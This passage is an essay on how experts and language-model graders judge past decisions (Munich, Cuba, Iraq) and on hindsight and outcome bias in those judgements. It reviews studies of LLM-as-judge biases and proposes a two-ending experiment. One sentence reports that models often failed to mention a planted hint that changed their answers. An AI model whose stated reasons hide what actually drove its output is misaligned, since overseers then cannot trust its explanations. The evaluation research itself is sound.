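The Republican and Democratic rankings of all 45 presidents have a correlation of about 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. For the seven from Reagan to Biden it is about 0.43. Republicans and Democrats agree on Buchanan, who failed to prevent the Civil War, and disagree about presidents whose policies they still argue over. This fits an earlier analysis, *Presidential Greatness in a Polarized Era* (Rottinghaus and Eady, 2020), which found that party and ideology altered the ratings only slightly overall.

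The rankings overstate how much the experts agree, though, because averaging many people's scores hides individual disagreement. At least one respondent gave Lincoln 10 out of 100. The Republican ranking is also less reliable because it rests on few people. The project's website lists 95 Democrats and only 15 Republicans among Rottinghaus and Vaughn's respondents, so the combined ranking mostly reflects the Democrats' views. A tester who recruits a panel of historians could easily get a similar imbalance, and a panel can agree closely because it leans one way.

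Verdicts on the same presidents also change over time. Between the 2015 and 2024 surveys, Andrew Jackson fell from 9th to 21st, while Ulysses Grant rose from 26th to 17th. Some of the movement may come from a different set of respondents, but the two political scientists also think that changing values affect the ratings. If so, an AI system could score worse in 2024 than in 2015 for the same advice on Jackson's decisions.

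### Doctors and preventable deaths

Medicine offers an analogy with much better measurements. Hospitals ask doctors to read the record of a patient who died and judge whether better care would have prevented the death. Like someone grading past advice, the doctor knows the ending, reads an incomplete file and has to imagine what a different choice would have led to. The analogy is limited because doctors can draw on many similar patients, and there are not many similar missile crises.

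In 2001 Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published a study whose title included the words "Preventability is in the Eye of the Reviewer". According to *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001), 14 specialists in internal medicine produced 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven American veterans' hospitals. California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors* reports that the reviewers judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and that 6% were probably or definitely preventable. The reviewers did not all agree, however.

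A critic replied in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2001), that 6% was remarkably close to the 8% in an earlier study, and that doctors rarely reach such similar estimates. But reviewers can agree on a rate without agreeing on cases. Two reviewers of the same 100 deaths could each call 6 preventable without choosing any in common. They would agree on the other 88, but their kappa would be slightly below zero. Likewise, two graders can give the same average mark without agreeing on individual answers.

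A later study, *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, measured agreement on individual deaths. Thirteen physicians rated how preventable the deaths were, with four ratings per case. A single reviewer's reliability was 0.14, where 1 means that differences between raters add no noise. The study reports a reliability of 0.68 for the average of four reviewers' ratings, but the standard formula for averaging predicts about 0.39 from a single-rater figure of 0.14, so the two numbers may come from different calculations. If one such reviewer were the grader, the correlation between the marks and the truth could not exceed the square root of 0.14, about 0.37.

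In another study, *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, committee members reviewed the same records twice. Agreement was good on whether medical care had harmed the patient, but only fair on whether the harm was preventable. When they named the suspected cause in nine cases, they agreed 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.5, but with so few cases the kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 1. The result on preventability matters more here, because it suggests that doctors can largely agree about what happened and still disagree about whether somebody should have acted differently. Historians of a diplomatic crisis are likely to have the same difficulty.

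### Why careful experts disagree

Historians can differ about the facts, including what officials wanted and knew. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Best and Worst Decisions in U.S. Foreign Policy* transcribes a launch event at which a questioner suggested that oil companies had largely driven the overthrow of Mosaddegh. Lindsay thought that President Eisenhower's worry about communism mattered more, since President Truman had refused the same British request. The answer affects the grade because whether a decision was sound depends partly on the decision-maker's aims. New documents can sometimes settle such disputes.

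Documents can't settle disagreements about values. In the Council's survey, 154 historians listed the Indian Removal Act of 1830 among the worst decisions. The act led to the expulsion of the Cherokee and other nations from their lands, and thousands died. *America's Worst Foreign Policy Decisions*, a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, calls the policy evil but objects to its place on the list because taking the land worked for the United States. The Council had asked about "interests and values" and left each respondent to weigh one against the other. A tester can reduce this kind of disagreement by stating whose interests count and how much, but historians who reject those values may still hesitate to call advice sound by that standard.

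Counterfactual claims cause a different problem. Ninety historians listed the bombing of Nagasaki among the worst decisions, while 58 listed Hiroshima. In the Council's podcast, the historian Christopher Nichols suggests that many of them are imagining an alternative history in which Japanese leaders who wanted peace would soon have sought something close to surrender. He adds that historians now know far more about the divisions in the Japanese high command than the Americans did at the time. Another reason, according to Dudziak, is that American leaders hardly deliberated between the two bombs. They did not wait to see how Tokyo would respond to the first, and a forecast of bad weather brought the second forward from 11 August to 9 August.

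Both reasons lead to the same vote, so a tally can't separate them, but they aren't equally useful to a grader. Dudziak's criticism concerns what the Americans knew and could have done, so it bears directly on whether the decision was sound. Nichols's depends partly on evidence from the other side that became available later, so it counts against the decision only to the extent that Washington could have suspected the split at the time.

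Historians may also agree on the facts and values but use different criteria for a bad decision. The writer at Lawyers, Guns & Money defines the stupidest decisions as unforced errors that most politicians of the time would not have made. He therefore leaves out the Vietnam War, which he thinks any major American politician would have stumbled into. His first choice is the embargo of 1807, in which President Jefferson cut off trade with Britain and France. Only 20 of the Council's historians listed the embargo among the worst decisions. The writer's criterion suits a grader of advice because she can apply it without knowing how the decision turned out, by finding out what other informed people recommended at the time. Its weakness is that a whole political class can make the same mistake, and an adviser who rightly warned against it would get no credit for disagreeing.

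Historians also have to decide where one decision stops and another begins. In Duck of Minerva's *The Best and Worst of U.S. Foreign Policy(?)* (2026), the political scientist Andrew Szarejko points out that the historians praised the Louisiana Purchase, through which the United States acquired vast territories inhabited by Native Americans, but condemned Indian removal. He finds this odd, because removal was always quite likely to follow from acquiring the land. An AI system that advised Jefferson to make the purchase in 1803 would score well if the grader considered only the treaty, and worse if she also counted the removal that the treaty made likely.

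### Munich, 1938

Historians have had all of these disagreements about British policy towards Hitler. In September 1938 Germany threatened to invade Czechoslovakia to seize the Sudetenland, a border region with about three million German speakers. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, flew to Germany three times, and at Munich he and the French prime minister agreed to give Hitler the region. Cheering crowds met Chamberlain when he returned. German troops were in Prague within six months, and Britain was at war within a year.

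Opinion of the Munich agreement changed with events. In 1940, after the German army had driven British forces out of France, three journalists writing as Cato published *Guilty Men*, which blamed Chamberlain and his colleagues for leaving the country unprepared. Winston Churchill, who had opposed the agreement at the time, argued against it again in *The Gathering Storm* (1948). For years afterwards, people used "appeasement" to mean a mistake. A. J. P. Taylor challenged this view in *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961). He portrayed Hitler as an opportunist rather than a man with a fixed plan, and described Munich as a triumph for the best in British life because it let the Sudeten Germans join the country to which many of them wanted to belong.

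At the start of 1968 the British government began releasing official papers after 30 years instead of 50, which soon opened the files on Munich. Historians could now read the advice of Chamberlain's military chiefs, who had told him that Britain and France could not prevent Germany from overrunning Czechoslovakia, and that Italy and Japan might join a war. Many historians became more sympathetic to him. But R. A. C. Parker's *Chamberlain and Appeasement* (1993) used the same archives to argue that Chamberlain had real alternatives, including a closer alliance with France, and had pursued his policy out of conviction.

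Historians therefore used new papers to correct the facts but kept disagreeing about Munich. Much of the remaining disagreement was about what would have happened if Britain and France had fought in 1938, which archives can't show. Chamberlain's defenders say that the extra year gave the air force time to build the fighters and radar stations that won the Battle of Britain in 1940. Williamson Murray argued in *The Change in the European Balance of Power* (1984) that Germany was much weaker in 1938 than in 1939, so Britain and France should have fought while Czechoslovakia still had an army and fortifications. Historians also disagree about values, such as how much Czech independence was worth to Britain, which had lost some 700,000 men in the previous war. Their verdicts also depend on whether they judge Munich as an attempt to keep the peace, which failed, or as a way of gaining time, which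 may have succeeded.

Some later discoveries can mislead a grader here, much as the tactical warheads in Cuba can. After the war, historians learned that German officers had planned to overthrow Hitler if he ordered the invasion. If the plot would have worked, standing firm might have led to his removal in 1938. But the British had heard something of this in August 1938, when a German conservative, Ewald von Kleist-Schmenzin, came to warn them and asked them to stand firm. Chamberlain discounted much of what he said, comparing him to the Jacobites, the exiles who had once assured the French court that Britain was ready to rise against its king. A fair case file would include the visit and the doubts about it, but not the detailed evidence of the plot that came out later.

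Suppose an AI system reads the file as it stood on 28 September 1938 and advises Chamberlain to accept a settlement. A grader in 1950 would almost certainly have failed that advice. A grader in the 1970s who had read the newly opened papers might have passed it, and one convinced by Parker would probably mark it down again. The advice and the outcome would be the same each time. Later graders had better evidence about what Chamberlain knew, but the verdict turned hostile again on the same documents, so new evidence explains only part of the change.

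### Agreement on the result

Near-unanimity about Iraq could mean that historians independently recognised an unsound decision, or only that they noticed a disastrous war. At the launch event the chairman, David Rubenstein, asked whether the result would have been the same if American troops had found weapons of mass destruction. Lindsay did not know, and added that the historians were also judging a long and costly occupation. But the invasion would reveal whether the weapons existed, so a historian judging only the soundness of the choice should treat their discovery only as evidence about how good the intelligence had been. If finding them would have changed many votes for other reasons, those votes were largely about the outcome.

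Remarks by Nichols, who was on the same panel, support this reading. He said that historians tend to "wait to see what outcomes look like", and that the decision to leave the Paris climate agreement may look better or worse in 25 years. Waiting is sensible for a historian who wants to know what a decision led to. For a tester, it means that historians often don't judge whether a decision was sound until its outcome has had time to influence their judgment.

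Reviews of hospital deaths suggest that people can agree on an outcome and still disagree about the decisions behind it. Every reviewer knew that the patient had died, but they agreed poorly on whether the doctors could have prevented the death. Historians who all regard the Iraq War as a failure might likewise disagree if asked to grade the decision to invade on the intelligence available in March 2003.

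For some decisions at the extremes, though, there is evidence from before the outcome. Lindsay says that President Johnson had excellent information when he sent combat troops to Vietnam in 1965, and that neither he nor McNamara, his defence secretary, believed they would win. Johnson said so in private telephone calls that he recorded. A president who expects to lose a war and enters it partly because he fears the political damage of staying out has made a questionable choice, whatever happens next. This is a much better reason for the 148 votes against that decision than the American defeat. The blogger who left Vietnam off his list could accept all of this and reply that other politicians would have done the same. He and Lindsay would then disagree about whether a widely shared error is still an error, and by the definition of soundness used here, it is.

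In the podcast, Lindsay's assessment of the Cuban missile crisis mixes reasons available at the time with hindsight. He praises Kennedy for setting up a process and taking his time, which Kennedy's advisers could have recognised as a virtue in October 1962. In the same answer, he says military force would have been a very bad idea because the Soviets had tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. Kennedy didn't know that, so if the answer key were based on Lindsay's whole argument, advice to strike would be marked down partly for not accounting for those weapons.

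Hindsight may also hide good decisions. Lindsay argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation About the Best and Worst U.S. Foreign Policy Decisions* that people overlook successes such as the peaceful reunification of Germany because the result now seems inevitable. Many people in 1990 feared that reunification would tear Europe apart, and the leaders of Britain and France opposed it. President George H. W. Bush supported it anyway, and 76 historians listed that decision among the best. Someone who thinks Germany was bound to reunite peacefully would see little skill in Bush's choice and give little credit to an adviser who recommended it.

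Historians agree most on the cases with the most famous endings, which both the graders and the AI system already know. Where experts disagree, as on Texas or Munich, a tester who accepts only one right answer would mark down advice that respectable scholars defend. She could instead record how the experts split and give partial credit to advice that, say, 40% of them support. That would at least avoid treating a narrow majority as the truth.

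The Council could have separated the quality of each decision from its outcome by also asking its historians how good the choice was, given what the decision-maker knew. If nearly every decision that turned out badly also received a low mark for soundness, then either the historians believe luck plays almost no part in foreign policy or they judged the choices by their results. Counting the decisions they called sound but unlucky would be a useful check.

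## Language models as graders

A tester with hundreds of pieces of advice to grade may not be able to afford historians, who also often disagree. She can have another language model grade the advice, as researchers now routinely do with many kinds of text. A model costs little and isn't subject to fatigue, but its training text describes how most famous crises ended, and some of its biases resemble those of human graders.

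### How a model grades

The tester sends the model a single prompt containing the case file, the advice and the rubric, and asks for a score with reasons in a format that a program can read. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) used a typical setup, in which the models returned a score from 0 to 5, a yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer was acceptable, and a written rationale. Because the score can vary from run to run, the tester usually repeats the request and averages the scores.

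Many of Baron and Hershey's students remembered their earlier mark and repeated it. A model that starts each request afresh can't do this unless the tester puts that mark in the prompt, so one model can grade both versions of a two-ending comparison.

Model graders have biases unrelated to how a decision turned out. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes how they tend to favor an answer because of its position when comparing two, and to prefer longer answers even when they are less clear. The better of the two invented memoranda on Cuba is about three times as long as the other, so a model that preferred it might only be rewarding length. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), quotations and references to books strongly influenced most of the models tested. Earlier work found that fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges too.

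### A grader that has read the ending

A tester who leaves the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis out of a case file still can't hide it from a model trained on histories of the crisis, whereas Fischhoff could hide outcomes from his students.

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measured how easily a date brings out this kind of memory. Jia gave 15 models monthly tables of economic data, most of them from 2005 to 2024, and asked for market predictions. One version of each table included its date, and another had no date or other identifying details. For each version, Jia measured how much more pessimistic each model was about crisis months, such as those of late 2008, than about calm years. Adding only the date widened this gap in all six models from 2026 and in four of the five from 2025, but in none of the three from 2024 that gave a usable measurement.

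Jia also put false dates on the tables. The models' pessimism tended to depend on the date, so a model could predict a slump from a calm month's figures if they were labeled 2008. The models were apparently drawing on training text about the labeled period.

A case file headed "20 October 1962" contains the same kind of trigger. Jia tested predictions rather than grades, so the experiment does not show how much remembering the outcome would change a grade. Removing the date is also unlikely to help much, because the mention of Soviet missiles in Cuba would still identify the event, whereas a table of economic figures is harder to recognize. Telling the model to forget may not work either. Jia cites a 2026 study in which a 52% performance gap remained between models told to ignore everything after a given date and models that really did not know what came after it.

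A grader that has memorized the crisis may reward any advice that matches Kennedy's choice, even if the adviser had no information about the outcome. An adviser that has memorized the crisis may also copy his choice. If the tester uses the same model for both jobs, the two errors reinforce each other.

Small models remember less, but using one as the grader does not easily solve the problem of hindsight. In Jia's test, three small models from 2024 correctly recalled the direction of past market movements only 43% to 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But the outcome of the missile crisis is far better known than the market's movement in a particular month, so small models may still remember it. Small models can also be poor graders. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model judged all 100 faultless pieces of work to be faulty.

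### Telling a model what happened

Jhang (2026), *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave current models a test much like Fischhoff's Experiment 2. Jhang used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, and fixed the hypotheses before collecting the main data. In separate requests, a model estimated how likely each outcome was without knowing what had happened, and then again after reading that the outcome had occurred. In the second request, Jhang told the model to ignore the outcome and predict from the situation alone.

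Fischhoff's students tried to ignore the reported ending but still rated its probability about 9 points too high. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Jhang ran at two settings, erred in the opposite direction, giving slightly lower estimates than they had without knowing the result. The low end of Jhang's statistical range for the drop was between 0.3 and 2.4 points. When Jhang removed the instruction to ignore the result, Sonnet's estimates rose by 3.9 points, and Gemini's rose by 0.9 at its higher setting.

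The models may therefore have overcorrected when told to ignore the result. A grader that overcorrected on the Cuban crisis would mark the blockade down because it had worked. Jhang cautions that the situations are public, so the models may have seen them in training, and that the initial estimates were noisy. One-line situations also lack the detailed causal story that makes a famous ending look inevitable, so the absence of a large bias here is weak evidence about how models would grade historical decisions.

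When Jhang asked Gemini at its higher setting for five weighted estimates instead of one, its answers moved 4.5 points towards the reported result. That is a bigger shift than removing the instruction caused in any of the models, so two testers with the same file and the same ending could measure different amounts of hindsight if they asked for answers differently.

Older studies found more bias. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ran 30,000 tests of 30 biases, including hindsight bias, on 20 models acting as business managers. Every bias appeared in at least some models. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated a study of hindsight in judgements of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in models than in people, according to Nakayashiki's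 *Lessons from Luck* (2026).

Grading advice is more like deciding whether somebody is responsible for an accident than estimating the odds of an everyday event. The most worrying result therefore comes from the more relevant task, but newer models have since replaced the ones tested. We can't tell from Jhang's result whether the newer models have improved on that task or only do well on easier material.

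Studies of other biases suggest that models are sometimes more biased than people and sometimes less. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite research on moral decisions in which rewording a problem shifted 45% of models' responses and 5% of people's. Jhang cites research on the rule that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. People broke it in 58.5% of their judgements and GPT-5 in 18.8%.

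### A good decision that fails by chance

Nakayashiki comes closest to testing outcome bias directly. The experiment holds the quality of a decision fixed and assigns its result arbitrarily. A model chose between two interchangeable software tools for a routine job, such as sending invoices. A log showed that one tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of several hundred runs and the other in 50% to 70%. Nakayashiki scripted an earlier run in which an agent used either the better or the worse tool and either succeeded or failed. The model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the earlier result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

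If the better of two tools has succeeded in 204 of 240 runs, one more failure should hardly matter, since it lowers the success rate only from 85.0% to 84.6%. Yet after a chance failure of the better tool, the 11 models in the study chose the worse one in 11.6% of cases when they read the lesson from that failure. They did so in only 0.4% of cases when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

The models varied widely around the average. Qwen 3.8 Max switched to the worse tool 39% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 28%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Opus dismissed the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool had succeeded, the models chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% without it. The Dutch doctors showed a similar asymmetry when they reviewed the abdominal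 case.

Some of the switching may have been reasonable. Half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and the effect in those was 4 percentage points. The effect was 18 points in the other half, where a model could suspect that a recent failure meant the tool had developed a fault. Only the 4-point effect is clearly an error, because the odds were known in those logs and uncertain in the rest.

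Nakayashiki measured the models' next choice, not how they would grade the previous one, so the results can't be converted into points on a rubric. Hearing about the failure barely affected the models until they also read a lesson about it. Graders often write their reasons before giving a score, and this result suggests that explaining a bad outcome first may lead a model to give a lower mark. The experiment can't confirm this, partly because the lesson also repeated the news of the failure.

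The standard instruction for writing a lesson after a failure asked for ways to recover, which encourages the writer to look for something to change. When Nakayashiki used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures and allowed the model to say that nothing needed changing, the rate fell from 11.6% to 3.1%. A tester who asks a grader "what went wrong?" only after a crisis ends badly is likely to push the grader toward finding fault too.

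### Earlier verdicts in the prompt

Testers often show a grader examples of advice that somebody has already marked. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how earlier verdicts affect later ones. They asked models to approve or deny borderline refund and claim requests under written policies, and showed them three similar past cases with their recorded decisions.

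In one case, a customer wanted a refund for a computer game after an update removed an advertised feature. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never approved the request in six tries when the three similar requests on record had been denied. When the researchers changed only those three decisions to approvals, it approved the request all six times. Over 65 requests, the same change raised its approval rate by 42 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 33. On invented policies, the increase was 31 to 54 points across three models.

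The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With the decisions hidden, DeepSeek approved a request 26 percentage points less often when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weaker beside them. The drop was about as large for requests that human reviewers would have approved as for those they would have denied, so it was not a correction towards the right answer.

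The study does not test outcome bias, because a recorded decision is somebody's verdict and the study never told the models what happened afterwards. It is still relevant to choosing examples for a model grader. If a tester includes marked advice on a very similar crisis, advice of middling quality may receive much the same mark, regardless of its merits. An example of superb advice may also make decent advice look poor. Examples from different crises should influence the mark less, because switching the recorded decisions changed approval by only 9 points when the past cases resembled some other request. But the effect of the facts hardly shrank.

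An earlier score for the same piece of work can also affect a new one. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models mark 20 fixed texts. In some requests, they added a note that the text was a revision, with a previous score drawn at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the models gave lower scores when the note was included. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 on a scale of 0 to 5, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's scores barely changed.

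Asking the model to reason step by step did not reduce the effect, nor did warning it to disregard the note, though the researchers tried these remedies on only one combination of model and task. In a separate experiment on a company's own data, the warning improved accuracy. The note gave the old score and identified the text as a revision, so the score alone may account for only part of the drop.

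The practical risk for a tester is letting the models on a panel see one another's marks. If they follow the first mark, averaging their marks may be little better than using one grader. The experiment did not test whether a decision's reputation, learned in training, affects a model the way an earlier score does.

### Faulty steps and unstated reasons

Process-based grading requires the grader to read the argument as well as the conclusion. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the biases of model graders. A grader with this bias checks the final answer but overlooks faulty steps in the reasoning.

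Mohammadi's experiment shows how much the instructions matter. It used a simulated customer-service desk, where the correct procedure is known exactly, and planted single faults in correct runs. In one fault, the agent paid a refund without checking that the customer was eligible, but the final reply looked normal. A 14-billion-parameter model that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of such faults, depending on their type. It flagged the faultless versions of the same runs just as often, so it could not tell the two apart.

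When the same model could read each step and had instructions to check them, it caught every one of these faults and raised no false alarms in 100 faultless runs. When it could read the steps but had to judge only the reply, it flagged faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than their faultless versions, compared with 100 points under the stricter instructions. A tester should therefore show the grader the advice and also tell it to check each claim against the file.

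Mohammadi's method of comparing each faulty version with the same text without the fault can also be used on a memorandum about Cuba, although such a memorandum has no procedure that makes a step simply right or wrong, and Mohammadi tested only two fairly small models. The tester could take the invented advice to bomb the missile sites and change one sentence to claim that the analysts found no operational missiles. A competent grader should give the altered memorandum a lower mark than the original. If it gives both the same mark, its comments on the use of evidence are of little value, even if they sound sensible.

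The grader's written reasons may not reveal what influenced the mark. In Anthropic's test of planted hints, models often failed to mention a hint that had changed their answer. Those models were answering questions, not grading, but there is no obvious reason why a grader would be more likely to mention that it remembered how a case ended. The reasons do sometimes help, as in the refund case, where DeepSeek's explanation cited "similar past cases".

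Likewise, a grader that mentions the tactical warheads in Cuba shows hindsight. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) applies this idea to forecasts. It searches a model's written rationale for claims the model could not have known at the time and weighs how much each one affected the prediction. Such a claim in a grader's reasons is good evidence of hindsight, but its absence doesn't show that the mark is free of it.

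### The missing experiment

None of these studies gives a model a case file and a piece of advice, changes only the ending, and compares the marks. The experiment would be straightforward to run:

1. Collect 40 cases from obscure episodes, or from real ones with the countries, names and details changed.
2. Ask each model, in a separate request, to name the episode and say how it ended. Discard the cases that it recognises.
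3. Write three pieces of advice for each case, one good, one middling and one poor.
4. Write a good ending and a bad ending that the file makes equally believable, and keep a version with no ending.
5. Prepare each version both with and without stated odds.
6. Have six models mark every combination five times, with the same rubric.

The main result for each model is the difference between its average marks under the good and bad endings. In the versions without stated odds, the tester should also ask the model for the probability of each ending, to tell hindsight from outcome bias. The three levels of advice matter because an ending may have little effect on the marks for plainly excellent advice, as the Dutch doctors' headache case suggested.

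This design needs 40 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 6 × 5 = 21,600 requests. Nakayashiki made about 124,000 for $543, and at that price these would cost about $95, though long case files would cost more. Finding 40 suitable cases would take much more effort, but using fewer would be a poor way to save work, because repeating a request makes the mark for that case more precise without giving any information about other cases. If the gap has a standard deviation of one mark across cases, its average over 40 cases has a standard error of 1 ÷ √40 ≈ 0.16 marks. That is small enough to detect a gap of half a mark, about the size of the smallest effect that Baron and Hershey found on people's ratings of decisions. Giving some of the same cases to historians would show whether the models' gap is larger or smaller than theirs.

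The experiment would measure the effect of an ending given in the prompt, which may differ from the effect of one learned in training. To study the effect of training, the tester could have the models grade the same advice on a famous crisis twice, once with the real names and once with invented ones, and leave the ending out of both versions. If advice to blockade earns 8 out of 10 for Cuba and 7 for an invented island, the obvious explanation is that the model remembers the outcome, but it also knows other things about Khrushchev, some of which might justify the higher grade.

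## Keeping the result out of the grade

A two-ending comparison measures how much the ending changes graders' marks, whether the graders are historians or language models. A tester can then try to keep the ending from influencing the graders, or estimate its effect and subtract it. Researchers have tested several ways to prevent the influence, but nearly always on judgments of how likely an outcome was, not on marks. The evidence is therefore mostly about hindsight bias, and a remedy that corrects those judgments may not reduce outcome bias.

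### Warnings and effort

The easiest remedy is to tell graders about the bias and ask them to avoid it. Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, a technical report behind a 1977 paper, tried this with 109 volunteers in Oregon. They read general-knowledge questions that each had two possible answers, such as whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese, with the correct one circled. For each question, they estimated the probability they would have assigned to that answer if they hadn't been told it was correct.

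One group received only these instructions. A second group also read that their responses were extremely important and that they should give the task as much attention as they could. A third read a description of the bias with a worked example. Fischhoff advised this group to think about how the wrong answer might have seemed to fit, and warned them not to overcorrect.

| Group | Average probability for the correct answer |
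|---|---|
| Had not seen the answers | 52.6% |
| Saw the answers | 62.2% |
| Saw the answers and read that they should work hard | 61.8% |
| Saw the answers and read about the bias | 63.1% |

Neither instruction helped. The comparison with the first row is imperfect, because Fischhoff took that figure from an earlier experiment and the volunteers chose their own sessions. But the three groups that saw the answers had such similar results that a large benefit from either instruction is unlikely.

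Other appeals to effort have failed too. Kamin and Rachlinski cite experiments in which making the task more personally relevant or rewarding unbiased answers did not help. In their own mock trial, the judge's warning also failed, even though it asked jurors to consider the other outcomes the city had faced. Like Fischhoff's third group, the jurors were told to think about alternatives but did not have to write any down.

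### Explaining the other ending

Requiring people to explain how things could have gone differently has worked better. Later researchers count Slovic and Fischhoff's 1977 study among those in which this weakened hindsight bias without removing it. Chen and colleagues successfully replicated the bias but did not test the remedy.

In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues tested the method on 194 neuropsychologists, giving them a case history and three possible diagnoses. Some estimated the probability of each diagnosis without knowing the answer, while others first read that a particular one was correct. When the researchers also asked for a reason each diagnosis might be right, fewer of the informed clinicians showed the bias. Kamin and Rachlinski describe the benefit of this and similar methods as limited.

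Asking for too many alternatives can make the bias worse. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) reports two experiments in which students read Fischhoff's passage about the Gurkha war and learned who had won. Some then had to list two ways the other side could have won, and others had to list ten. The table shows the average probability of the reported victory. For the first experiment, the researchers calculated it by subtracting the students' estimate for the other side from 100%.

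| What the students did | Experiment 1 (56 students) | Experiment 2 (79 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Heard no ending | 44.8% | 48.3% |
| Heard the ending and listed nothing | Not tested | 58.2% |
| Heard the ending and listed two alternatives | 55.3% | 54.3% |
| Heard the ending and listed ten alternatives | 75.9% | 68.0% |

Students who had to find ten alternatives gave the reported victory a much higher probability than those who found two. The ten-alternative group managed fewer than seven on average in the first experiment and fewer than nine in the second, and they rated the task as difficult. Sanna and colleagues think the students took this difficulty as a sign that the war could hardly have ended any other way. This explanation fits the earlier finding that people show less hindsight bias when they struggle to list ten reasons for what did happen.

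The evidence that listing two alternatives removes the bias is weak. In the second experiment, students who listed two did not differ significantly from those who heard no ending or from those who listed none. In the first experiment, they were still about ten points above the students who heard no ending, which is close to the average bias Fischhoff found in 1975. With fewer than 20 students in most groups, a gap of that size can easily be statistically insignificant.

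Specialists may have the opposite problem. Tetlock and Lebow's experts judged alternative endings to the Cuban missile crisis more likely when they considered them in detail, perhaps because someone who knows the crisis well can easily think of ways it could have gone wrong. Considering alternatives can move an estimate in either direction, and graders have no way to tell how far it should move. A tester could reasonably ask each grader for one or two ways the blockade might have led to war, such as a Soviet captain refusing to stop, but she can't assume that the resulting estimate matches what the grader would have said in October 1962.

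### Hiding the ending

A grader who doesn't know how a case ended can't be influenced by the outcome, but it is hard to keep the outcome from her. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split negligence trials in two, so that the jury judges the defendant's precautions before it hears about the accident. They say this may be the only way to eliminate the bias, but jurors would probably guess from the lawsuit itself that something had gone wrong. Graders may likewise suspect that a case is in a test because it ended in disaster. A tester can weaken that suspicion by including cases in which nothing much happened.

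Obscure cases are the simplest solution, but a grader who knows little about a period may judge advice about it badly. Historians' retrodictions may offer a way around this. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses this term for explicit predictions about what unseen documents will show, and proposes that scholars make them. In a retrodiction tournament, organisers would give specialists the background to recently released papers and ask them to predict what the papers say. Britain's National Archives hold back many government documents for 20 years, so there is a regular supply of suitable material.

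A tester could adapt the idea by taking a minor decision from a newly opened file. A specialist in the period would understand the governments and the constraints but would not know how that dispute ended. The tester would have to run the test before anyone publishes an account of the file, and the method works only for decisions too minor to have become known in other ways.

Retrodictions could also help the tester choose graders for a crisis so famous that she can't hide how it ended. She could ask historians to predict the recommendation in a memorandum they haven't read, then prefer those who predict well, since they seem able to reconstruct what officials thought. Nobody has shown that this skill makes someone a fairer grader.

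For the Cuban crisis, the tester's remaining option is to disguise the episode. She can change the names and the decade, but graders would probably still recognise two superpowers, an island and a blockade. If she also replaces the missiles and removes the superpowers, the advice will no longer be about the same problem. Whatever she changes, she should ask graders afterwards whether they recognised the episode, because asking beforehand will make them look for it.

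### Marking first and revealing later

Where hiding the ending works, the tester can reveal it after the grader has read the case file and the advice and submitted a mark with reasons. The grader then marks the advice again. The tester keeps both marks and uses the first as the grade for soundness.

Graders need to write down the first mark because they may misremember it. In another of Fischhoff's experiments, volunteers gave probabilities for possible answers and then spent about an hour on unrelated tasks. Some then saw the correct answers, and everybody tried to recall their original figures. Those who had seen the answers recalled 53% of their figures exactly, while the others recalled 66%. When those who had seen the answers were wrong, they usually remembered giving the correct answer a higher probability than they had. For example, volunteers had given an average probability of 13%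 to Aladdin being Chinese. Those who later learned that this was correct remembered giving it 25%.

At a clinicopathologic conference, a type of teaching session, a physician works through a difficult case in front of colleagues, and a pathologist then reveals the diagnosis. Dawson, Arkes and colleagues (1988) interrupted eight such conferences at two points to collect estimates from the audience. The format suits grading because the audience has the same facts as the presenter until the pathologist speaks.

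The tester can add a stage between the grader's first mark and the result. In an obscure case where, as with the tactical warheads in Cuba, some facts came out only years later, the tester would disclose those facts first and then the result. A grader who lowers the mark after the first disclosure is blaming the adviser for not knowing something nobody knew. If she lowers it only after the second, the result itself has probably influenced her. She may also change a mark for a good reason, such as noticing a warning in the file that she had missed, so the tester should ask her to cite the page that justifies each change.

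A grader may leave her first mark unchanged simply to be consistent, as many of Baron and Hershey's raters did. Staged marking is a good way to protect the first mark, but unchanged marks don't show that graders are unbiased, so it is a poor way to measure bias.

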